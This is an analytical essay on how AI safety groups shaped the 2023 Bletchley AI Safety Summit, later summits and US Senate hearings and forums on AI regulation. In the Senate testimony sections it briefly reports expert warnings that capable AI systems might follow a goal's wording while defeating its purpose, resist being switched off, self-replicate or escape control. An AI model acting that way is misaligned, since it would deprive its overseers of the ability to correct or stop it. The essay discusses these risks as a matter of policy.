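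Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act made the earliest dated request for a summit. In *A call to action on very powerful AI* (2023), they asked the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a "high-level global Summit" where governments would agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They made the request on 17 April, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* (2023), less than four weeks after the date on the pause letter.

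The members cited the letter, and although they thought some of its statements alarmist, they agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. FLI therefore helped prompt the request for a summit, although it had asked for a moratorium. FLI later told the British government that its letter had drawn "a formal reply from the European Parliament". This overstated the reply's status, since only twelve of the Parliament's 705 members had signed it.

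The next request came from PauseAI, a new campaign group. Before a protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) urged governments to discuss the dangers of AI at a summit. The group argued that a pause had to be international because companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily and no country wanted to pause first. In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, it describes persuading one government to host such a meeting as its primary goal. Britain announced its summit fifteen days after the protest, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the protesters influenced the decision.

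On 30 May, FLI came close to proposing a summit when it called for AI treaties and an international agency, because governments would have had to meet to create either.

The British government gave its reasons in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which mentions the experts who had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity, a G7 meeting in Japan, and talks in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but credits no policy organisation with the proposal. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, spoke of the moment "when the Prime Minister decided to hold the summit". Someone may have suggested it to Sunak privately, but the dated documents do not name any organisation as the source of the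 idea.

### What GovAI, CLTR and FLI wanted from it

GovAI's advice came first, on 10 July, according to the commentary *On the UK Summit*. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim reported ideas from a small expert workshop that GovAI held without government involvement. They did not present them as a consensus or as GovAI's official view.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) worked more closely with officials, running workshops on policy for foundation models with RAND Europe and the government's Office for AI. It set out its hopes for the summit in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*. On 10 September the Future of Life Institute sent Sunak and Michelle Donelan a draft declaration for governments to sign and a plan for the months after the summit.

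| Subject | GovAI's workshop | CLTR | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Extreme risks from AI | Making AI companies accountable for safety | Catastrophic accidents and misuse, introduced with harms that algorithms had already caused |
| China | Several participants for inviting it, one against | No stated position | Invite it, along with the other major AI powers |
| Binding rules | Mostly voluntary promises, though Britain might present plans for licensing | Compulsory reporting, and a date for wider regulation, such as the end of 2024 | Compulsory audits, and licences for large training runs |
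| Follow-up | Annual summits and expert working groups | Government plans for enforcement | A summit every six months, and a blueprint for a global agency |

Workshop participants argued for inviting China because nobody else was likely to. The OECD and the G7 would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. If China did not adopt responsible policies, every other country would still be exposed to the risks, and export controls on chips would probably only delay China's most dangerous models. Participants also thought that China would accept global rules more readily if it had helped to write them. The participant who disagreed thought China's presence would make the meeting less productive, because other guests might be less keen to come and some subjects would be harder to discuss frankly. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that smaller side meetings could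 ease this problem.

The government was slow to decide whether to invite China. After the announcement, Downing Street said only that it would invite "like-minded" countries, and senior Conservative MPs urged Sunak to include China, The Independent reported. China attended, and the organisers handled its participation much as the workshop had suggested. Its minister took part in the first day and in a session for all countries on the second, while Sunak chaired a separate meeting on safety testing with "like-minded" governments and AI companies. Clifford denied that China had refused to join the testing agreement. He told MPs that the organisers had never planned to include China, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and the testing required close cooperation on security.

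CLTR was most concerned with enforcement. It wanted companies to make their White House commitments more detailed, so that outsiders could tell when a company had broken one. It thought compulsory reporting was achievable and useful, since governments could introduce it while they worked out the rest of their regulation. It also wanted Britain to explain its plans for regulating AI, because a country that had chosen not to legislate would find it hard to lead others.

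CLTR feared that the summit would consist mainly of company chiefs talking to national leaders. It wanted independent experts and civil society groups to have a central role, both for their knowledge and to balance the influence of industry. It also wanted them involved in the preparations, since governments would probably settle many of the agreements in advance. This concern was well founded, because the countries issued their joint declaration on the first day, when guests who had just arrived had little chance to change it.

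FLI had the most ambitious plan. It asked governments to appoint a working group to design an international agency that would identify risks, promote common standards and help with enforcement. Britain would be the temporary secretariat, and the design would be ready for a second summit in May 2024. As a possible model, FLI pointed to the International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues had recently proposed. Six months is very little time to design such an agency, though FLI was asking only for a design and not a finished treaty.

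Some of FLI's other advice was easier to follow. It recommended that companies submit their safety plans before the summit so that other governments could examine them, and Donelan asked for such plans that month. It also suggested leaving autonomous weapons off the agenda because diplomats were already discussing them elsewhere. Its list of experts to involve in the preparations included Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim of GovAI, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Beth Barnes of ARC Evals.

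### How the agenda narrowed to frontier AI

In June the UK government said the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". When it announced Bletchley Park as the venue, it changed this to the risks of AI "especially at the frontier of development". On 25 September it narrowed the subject further in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which focuses on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

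Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own policies. They wanted to avoid duplicating work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and to keep the discussion small, with about 100 participants. But they included specialised systems with dangerous abilities in the summit's scope, because they could not be sure the riskiest future systems would be general-purpose.

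The government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Anderljung and colleagues' July definition had also required that a model could be dangerous. Officials said they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, but did not name any. GovAI's workshop and FLI had both concentrated on extreme risks, so the narrower agenda suited them, but that does not show they caused it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience heard some people at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit, claim that technology companies had driven the narrow focus to control the debate about regulation.

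The discussions at Bletchley were somewhat broader than the September plan. One session covered AI's effects on society, and government researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed to be working class.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists FLI, CAIS, CLTR, GovAI and ARC Evals' parent, the Alignment Research Center, as confirmed attendees, so all five organisations had places. The 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list also included critics of the focus on extinction, such as the AI Now Institute.

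In an open letter to Sunak, reported by NEN, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners said that Big Tech dominated the summit and that it was a "missed opportunity" for the communities and workers most affected by AI. The UK government pointed to 24 preparatory events with a wider range of groups. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that people had "massively oversold" the division between present harms and existential risks.

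### FLI's draft and the Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration on 1 November. The table compares FLI's September draft with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| FLI's draft | Bletchley Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and misuse could be catastrophic | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Match |
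| No country can contain the risks alone | Many risks are "inherently international" | Match |
| Governments must lead, and regulate advanced AI carefully | Risk-based policies that may differ by country, and a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Weakened |
| Standards, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing | Weakened |
| Compulsory audits by third parties before deployment | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Weakened |
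| More public money for safety research | Support for an international research network, with no sum | Weakened |
| Another summit every six months | Another meeting in 2024 | Weakened |
| Companies share information with the British taskforce | Encouragement to be transparent about plans for managing risks | Weakened |
| Monitoring of large concentrations of compute | – | Missing |
| Limits on open release of dangerous models | – | Missing |
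| Better cybersecurity at AI companies | – | Missing |
| Liability law adapted to AI | – | Missing |
| A working group to design a global agency | Cooperation through existing forums and future summits | Missing |

FLI and the governments agreed mainly about the danger. Their agreement is poor evidence that British officials worked from FLI's draft, because hundreds of scientists and executives had already said much the same in the extinction statement. The countries did not mention extinction, but it was new for governments, including China's, to describe the possible harm from AI as catastrophic.

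They were much vaguer about what to do. On the risks of frontier AI, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide whether any action is appropriate. By the four-part test, the declaration has actors but little else. Clifford told MPs that it was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. He also explained that finding common ground with China meant keeping it fairly general.

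The governments included several subjects that FLI's draft had left out, such as privacy, bias, human rights and help for developing countries. These subjects made the declaration broader than the September agenda and may have made it easier for some countries to accept.

Participants also discussed stronger measures. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Another suggestion was that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe. This resembles FLI's proposal to prohibit the deployment of any model that fails an audit, but is stricter because a developer would need positive evidence of safety. Participants also wanted governments to test models earlier, including during training. They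 left these proposals for later summits. Clifford told MPs that open release was among the hardest subjects, which probably explains why the declaration does not limit it.

The summit's success depends on which advice it is judged against. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested, as a minimum, a shared statement that extreme risks were a global priority, and the declaration comes close to that. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues called the meeting "largely a success". CLTR saw "real, if high-level, progress" but still wanted governments to set requirements for companies and Britain to consult civil society more widely. The summit achieved much less when judged against FLI's draft, because governments accepted the draft's warning but almost none of its rules.

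### The scientific report

The countries also agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio had signed both 2023 statements and was already advising the British government through its AI taskforce. FLI had also proposed him as the speaker on misuse.

Clifford cautiously compared the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Each of the 28 countries would nominate experts, who would preferably be academics and could not have large commercial interests. A small secretariat in the British technology department would help write the text. The experts would summarise existing research without doing new studies or recommending policies. Leaving out policy recommendations made it easier for China and the United States to take part, since neither had to accept another country's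 policy to agree on the evidence.

One MP worried that a report by so many countries would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit was only six months away, and that Bengio had promised to have something ready by then. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024 and its first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

The report has less power than the agency FLI wanted, since it cannot set standards or inspect companies. But it gave governments a shared account of the risks, one that did not come from the companies. This was part of what CLTR had hoped independent experts would provide.

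On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies endorsed the statement on safety testing, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. Clifford thought the further meetings were an achievement in themselves, because they would let governments check every six to twelve months whether they were living up to the declaration. FLI had asked for a meeting every six months, but the summits were six months apart only once.

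### From Seoul to New Delhi

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits, though the hosts would decide the agenda. South Korea mostly kept to this in May 2024, although the organisers had already dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and 27 countries signed a new statement, according to PauseAI. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists both China and FLI as participants.

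France moved further from a focus on safety. It postponed its meeting from November 2024 to February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. PauseAI had heard that safety would be only one of five tracks, and complained that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had compared worries about AI to the fear of computer failures in the year 2000. Almost any French agenda would have disappointed PauseAI, because it wanted a treaty to halt AI development.

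GovAI's researchers had also become less ambitious. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wanted the hosts to secure the future of the summit series, attract senior officials from the United States and China, and demonstrate progress on existing safety commitments. Eighteen months earlier, GovAI's workshop had discussed new international institutions. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

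India hosted the latest meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of the seven themes for discussion. Switzerland is due to host the next meeting, titled "AI Summit", in Geneva in 2027, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Safety Summit 2023*.

Catastrophic risk has therefore stayed on the agenda but lost the central place it had at Bletchley. One reason is probably that each host could choose its summit's subject, and most governments have more immediate interests in AI, such as investment and access to the technology. A permanent agency like the one FLI proposed might have kept the focus on safety, but the governments at Bletchley did not agree even to design one.

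Some of the specialised work moved to smaller meetings. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and the British institute held a conference there on companies' safety frameworks. The network's first members were nine countries and the European Union, and China was not among them.

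## Testimony to the US Congress

Congress had the power to compel AI companies to be careful, since most of the leading labs are American, while governments at the Bletchley summit could only encourage them. Senators took evidence in two very different settings, beginning more than five months before the summit.

Senate committee hearings are public. Each witness submits written testimony, gives a short speech and answers questions from senators of both parties in timed rounds. The government later publishes a word-for-word transcript. The AI Insight Forums, which Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer ran in autumn 2023, were closed to the public. Schumer's office published participants' written statements, which could be up to five pages long, but no transcript of the discussions.

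### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held its hearing two weeks before the extinction statement appeared. The witnesses listed in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of large language models.

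When a senator asked what rules he would write, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also called for safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and for independent audits of whether companies complied.

Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the government requires for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products after release. Montgomery disagreed with Marcus and Altman about creating a new regulator. According to PBS, she asked for "precision regulation". This meant rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules of this kind come too late for general-purpose models.

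According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties backed the idea of an agency at the hearing, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

### The July witnesses on the danger

On 25 July, four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three had signed the extinction statement, and Russell quoted it in full in his written testimony. Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter, but neither asked the senators for a general pause. Blumenthal told them he did not think a pause would happen.

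Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Some steps in making one require expert knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which keeps most people from trying. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to check whether AI could supply that knowledge. Amodei reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that current models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

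Amodei based his timescale on extrapolation. He treated the power of an AI system as roughly the number of chips used in training, multiplied by the speed of each chip and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that speed doubled every one to two years and that efficiency doubled every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that power was growing about 6- to 20-fold a year. These figures do not measure how much biological skill each increase brings, so the forecast also depended on Anthropic's judgement of how quickly its own test results were improving.

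The forecast has held up fairly well. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic added its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, which might help novices but is still some way short of supplying every missing step.

Bengio was more worried about losing control of AI. He had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. The possibility that it could arrive within five years alarmed him, because regulators and scientists would probably need longer to prepare.

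Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow the wording while defeating the purpose. A capable AI system might do the same, and might also resist being switched off, since it could not achieve its goal once it was off. He thought developers could not safely fix such loopholes one at a time if each caused serious harm before they found it.

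He identified four conditions for a catastrophe, all of which governments could influence: who has access to a powerful system, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. An AI system that controls weapons, for instance, can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

Russell had studied the problem of controlling AI for a decade, and his main complaint was that nobody understood how large language models worked. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or win office. Russell (2023) argued in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that the models might therefore have absorbed such goals, and that nobody could find out which.

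He gave no date for human-level AI. He thought more data and computing power would probably not be enough to reach it, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. But he warned against relying on their absence. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

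### What they asked for

The witnesses' requests overlapped, but each of them had a different idea of what would make AI safe.

| Subject | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | New models must pass safety tests before release | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems | Licences for providers, and registration of systems and hardware |
| Dangerous systems | Tests during training, to catch problems early | Criminal penalties for developing or deploying them | Removal from the market, possibly with fines |
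| Chips and compute | Keep chips and chip-making equipment from hostile actors | Registration of models above a set amount of training compute | Hardware that checks software is safe before running it |
| Control of models | Strict cybersecurity at the labs | Only licence-holders may obtain the most capable models | A reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies |
| Regulator | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or any body that could act quickly | One new agency | One new agency |
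| Research | Better tests | Defences against rogue AI | Systems with provable safety |
| International rules | – | A treaty and a UN agency | A coordinating body |

Amodei's main proposal was mandatory testing. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and wanted Congress to make the White House's voluntary tests compulsory, with a pass mark that every model would have to reach before release. He conceded that this might slow AI development substantially and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". But he told the senators that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without better measurement any regulator would be a "rubber stamp". Two months later Anthropic adopted its responsible scaling policy, which applied some of the same ideas to the company.

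Russell wanted stronger evidence of safety than a passed test. He told the subcommittee that designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in ten million years. Engineers could meet it because they understood their materials and designs, whereas AI developers had no comparable understanding of their models. He proposed banning certain behaviours outright, including self-replication, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and helping terrorists to build biological weapons. If a system did any of these, the company would have to withdraw it until the company could show that the system would never do so again.

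Russell hoped this rule would redirect private money towards safety, since no government could match the roughly $10 billion a month that he believed was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI. Nobody needs to define a dangerous model in advance to apply the rule, but some of the behaviours on his list could do irreversible harm the first time they occur. Amodei wanted models tested before release and a power to recall them afterwards, because he expected the tests to miss something at least once.

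Bengio doubted that regulation would be enough by itself. He told the senators that, by his calculations, good rules might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but that some people would ignore them. He therefore wanted a network of secure laboratories to develop defences. The laboratories would be non-profit, to keep commercial interests out, and spread across several countries, so that no single government controlled the results in case one stopped being democratic.

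The witnesses also disagreed about who should regulate AI. Russell and Bengio wanted a single new agency. They argued that Congress could not rewrite the law every time the technology changed, and that other countries needed one American body to deal with. Amodei said he was "very agnostic" on the question and cared more about speed. He told the senators to aim to have restraints in place in 2025 or 2026, possibly even 2024.

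Blumenthal tended to merge these views. He said he thought all three agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it might be a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two to three years referred to biological weapons, not superhuman AI. The exchange is in *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing.

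The policy organisations' work also reached senators through other people's written testimony. Bengio thanked Dan Hendrycks of CAIS for comments on his draft. Bengio's list of measures links to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had come out 19 days earlier, and to the paper by Yonadav Shavit that FLI had used in its April brief. Amodei pointed to the Alignment Research Center's tests for systems that might escape control.

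### What the senators wanted to discuss

Catastrophe took up only part of the hearing, which lasted two and a quarter hours. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about musicians whose styles AI could copy. Hawley thought the real nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic and read out a report that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for helping to clean up ChatGPT.

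In his opening remarks, Blumenthal said he had already concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He also saw agreement forming on rules that included licensing, outside testing and disclosure. He had read the witnesses' written testimony by then, so it may have helped to persuade him. Later he asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do, and all three witnesses nodded. The framework that he and Hawley published in September included both incident reporting and licensing.

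### The nine forums

Schumer organised the AI Insight Forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 experts took part in nine meetings:

- **13 September:** an opening session on AI in general
- **24 October:** innovation
- **1 November:** the workforce, then high-impact uses of AI
- **8 November:** elections and democracy, then privacy and liability
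- **29 November:** transparency, intellectual property and copyright
- **6 December:** long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", then national security

The first was by far the most famous. According to VentureBeat, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, along with representatives of film studios, screenwriters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The question did not specify what that role would be, which made it easy to agree on.

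### Tegmark's case for FLI

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, spoke at the second forum. Other participants included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. The subject was innovation, so Tegmark argued that a country could have nearly all the benefits of AI without building the most dangerous kind.

*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) divided AI into three categories. Narrow systems do one task. Controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks, up to about the level of the brightest people and perhaps beyond it in some fields. "Uncontrollable" systems far exceed people at almost everything. Tegmark thought the first two could produce decades of accelerating growth, and that companies were pursuing the third because of competition and profit.

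He then made five recommendations:

- **Licences:** Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable.
- **Security and registration:** Developers would have to meet cybersecurity standards. Anyone acquiring or renting large amounts of computing hardware, or starting a large training run, would have to register.
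- **A federal authority:** One body would regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies, which would keep responsibility for narrow systems in their own fields.
- **Liability:** Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm they caused, and Section 230 would not protect them.
- **Research:** The government would spend more on safety, on measuring risks and on defences.

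FLI had made most of these demands before, but Tegmark's statement also proposed something close to a permanent version of the pause. The government would refuse all licences to develop uncontrollable AI until it was "absolutely certain" that adequate safeguards existed. No regulator requires absolute certainty that aircraft or medicines are safe, so this would be a ban in practice.

It is hard to tell when the ban applies. Tegmark defined the third category as systems that people cannot control, and almost nobody would argue for licensing those. Companies such as OpenAI would reply that they intended to build a superhuman system that people could control. Tegmark gave no compute threshold or other test that officials could use to tell a very capable system in the second category from one in the third.

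Tegmark argued that regulation can help an industry, citing the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Engineers at the company that made the faulty mechanism had noticed the problem but failed to warn customers. Tegmark said the accident nearly destroyed the American nuclear industry and was the reason no new plants were authorised for more than 30 years. The accident did great damage, but utilities had already been cancelling reactors because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The comparison supports his point that a disaster can set a technology back, though the accident probably set nuclear power back less than he claimed.

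### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum met on the morning of 6 December, with an hour on long-term risks and an hour on solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) reminded everyone of the letter calling for a six-month pause. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen, whether developers should release their models openly, and whether other countries would follow if the United States restrained its own companies. He also asked the guests for new metaphors, because he had heard enough comparisons of AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

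Fifteen guests are on the list in Senator Schumer's office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*:

- **Companies and investors:** Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Madry (OpenAI), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics), Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz) and Andrew Ng (AI Fund)
- **Universities:** Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Renée Cummings and Alexander Titus
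- **Non-profits and think tanks:** Malo Bourgon (MIRI), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Hodan Omaar (ITIF) and Okezue Bell (Fidutam)

None of the witnesses represented FLI, CAIS, CLTR, GovAI or ARC Evals. Those who warned of catastrophic risk were mostly scientists, and MIRI was the most pessimistic organisation to take part.

Bourgon argued in five pages that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. In the discussion he stressed that such systems would be unlike earlier technologies. He wrote afterwards that "we can't just use the same playbook" of the last fifty years (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon 2023). If he is right, the usual comparison with aircraft or medicines is too optimistic, because regulators in those fields learned much of what they know from accidents that people survived.

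To emphasise how fast the technology was moving, Bengio (2023) recalled in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. Russell, the other July witness to return, had set out his case at length then. Casagrande (2023) wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* that his firm had worked with AI developers since February on the risk of biological misuse, designing tests and running controlled experiments.

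Some other guests thought the whole subject was exaggerated. Ng, who had opposed the pause in March, described AI as a general-purpose technology with many benefits and "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Omaar urged senators to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims, and pointed out in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that people often greet a technological breakthrough by predicting that it will escape human control and destroy humanity.

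That history justifies asking for evidence, but it cannot show that the latest warning is false. Haven (2023) made a better sceptical argument, about priorities, in *Written Statement*. It held that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to stop the harm AI was already doing to Americans, through enforceable rules on accountability, transparency, civil rights and data. Such rules would give a government inspectors, powers and experience that it could later use against larger dangers. CAIS had made a similar argument in June. But rules on discrimination or privacy would not, on their own, have led anyone to test whether a model could help someone make a virus.

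Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than the experts who had issued public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists points on which he thought everyone could agree. One was that competition among open-source developers could help improve safety, provided that the leading companies took a more modular approach. Yet in July Bengio had told senators that an immediate fix for some of the dangers was to stop releasing large trained models. Either Bengio had softened his view or Schumer was overstating the agreement, and people outside the room cannot tell which without a transcript.

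### Closed doors and company leaders

The forums drew complaints before the first one began. Axios (2023) reported on 12 September that the format and the guests were in dispute, and predicted that the substantive work would happen in committees anyway. Hawley refused to attend the first forum, objecting that senators were inviting the biggest monopolies to advise them in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that senators could not question the executives openly.

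The Senate AI Working Group, which organised the forums, defended its choice of guests in its final report. It wrote that each forum had aimed to include start-ups and established companies, hardware and software suppliers, academics, and civil society groups, from think tanks to unions and civil rights leaders. Privacy can also help a discussion, because people may admit doubts they would not express on television.

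The organisers can reasonably defend their guest lists, at least those after September. Company executives dominated the first forum. At the eighth, seven of the fifteen people on the Senate's list came from companies and investment firms, and they disagreed among themselves. Kaplan had signed the extinction statement, whereas Ng thought such fears were overblown. Unions were less visible that day. Axios (2023) had expected Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO to attend. She is not on the list, but she may have attended without submitting a statement.

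The forums' secrecy was the more serious problem. In the July hearing, Hawley had asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei could not remember exactly, but agreed that press reports of Google paying $300 million for at least 10% sounded "broadly correct". Voters could then consider that stake when judging his advice. In the forums, a chief executive could submit a polished statement without facing any such question on the record. The forums may still have taught senators a lot, but hearings were better for testing what companies told them.

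### The Senate roadmap and the bills

After the last forum, Rounds told reporters that the organisers were considering "five or six" bills, as Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported. Schumer was more cautious, calling a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious", according to Fortune (2023). The four organisers published their roadmap in May 2024. It recommended that the government work towards spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development, and left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees.

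| Request from 2023 | Roadmap of May 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing agency | Not included | Congress has not created one |
| Compulsory tests before release | Committees should work out when to require them | Testing was still voluntary in December 2026 |
| Funding for tests and shared research computers | Fund NIST, and pass the CREATE AI Act to set up a national research resource | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
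| Liability for developers | Committees should consider whether the law needs clarifying | Blumenthal and Hawley's bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230 lapsed too |
| Action on superhuman AI | Committees should define human-level AI and assess its risks | No law followed |

The roadmap preserved the requests for money best, since nearly everyone at the forums could support more research. It turned the requests that would have restrained companies into questions for further study. For example, Amodei had specified that models must pass tests before release, but the roadmap proposed only a framework for deciding when the government should require an evaluation.

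The bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, as all unpassed bills do. By then the politics had changed as well. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, at a hearing about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI, and the senators were mostly friendly, according to Fortune (2025). Altman, who had been the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, no longer supported it, at least for the moment.

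In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Of the later proposals, it follows most closely from the July 2023 hearing, but Congress has not enacted it. Congress did pass a much narrower measure that year, the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including those made with AI. Blumenthal had also raised that problem in July 2023, when it already had identifiable victims.

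In April 2026 members of the House held their own informal discussion, a subcommittee roundtable with AI executives and academics. The questions again covered a wide range of topics, including sexual images, military systems that might refuse to take lethal action, and AI's energy use, according to an article republished by Representative Min's office.

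## Meetings, secondments, fellowships and funding

Private briefings and staff secondments, unlike congressional hearings, may leave no public record. Much of what the public knows about them comes from two Politico investigations, one about Britain, published on 14 September 2023, and one about Washington, published on 13 October. Both focused on effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of its wealthiest donors, who consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, paid for much of the policy work on catastrophic risk.

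### Downing Street and the technology department

CLTR presented *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper on rules for the most capable models, at 10 Downing Street. The prime minister's special advisers on AI attended, along with a director and deputy director from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Politico took these details from a CLTR memo. Special advisers are political appointees who work closely with ministers, so they could take CLTR's ideas straight to Rishi Sunak.

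CLTR also lent the department an employee on a temporary secondment, presumably Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy. According to an August update that Politico saw, she was about to start working there one day a week, helping with AI policy before the Bletchley summit. She was already advising several of the department's policy teams informally.

A secondee can explain technical questions, comment on drafts and tell officials which options outside experts take seriously, but does not decide policy. Whittlestone had little time for this, at one day a week for a few months, but few people knew the proposals better. She had co-written both the licensing paper and the May paper on testing models for extreme risks. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* also lists her as an affiliate of GovAI. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, she attended the first day of the summit as well.

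GovAI confirms in its annual report that it did similar work, writing several memos for British policymakers and giving the department "implementation capacity through secondments". The wording suggests that its staff helped to carry out policy as well as advise on it. The report does not name the secondees or describe their tasks.

Markus Anderljung had been a specialist adviser in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, but by 2023 he had left and was GovAI's head of policy. His old job gave him experience and probably contacts, but no authority over AI policy that year.

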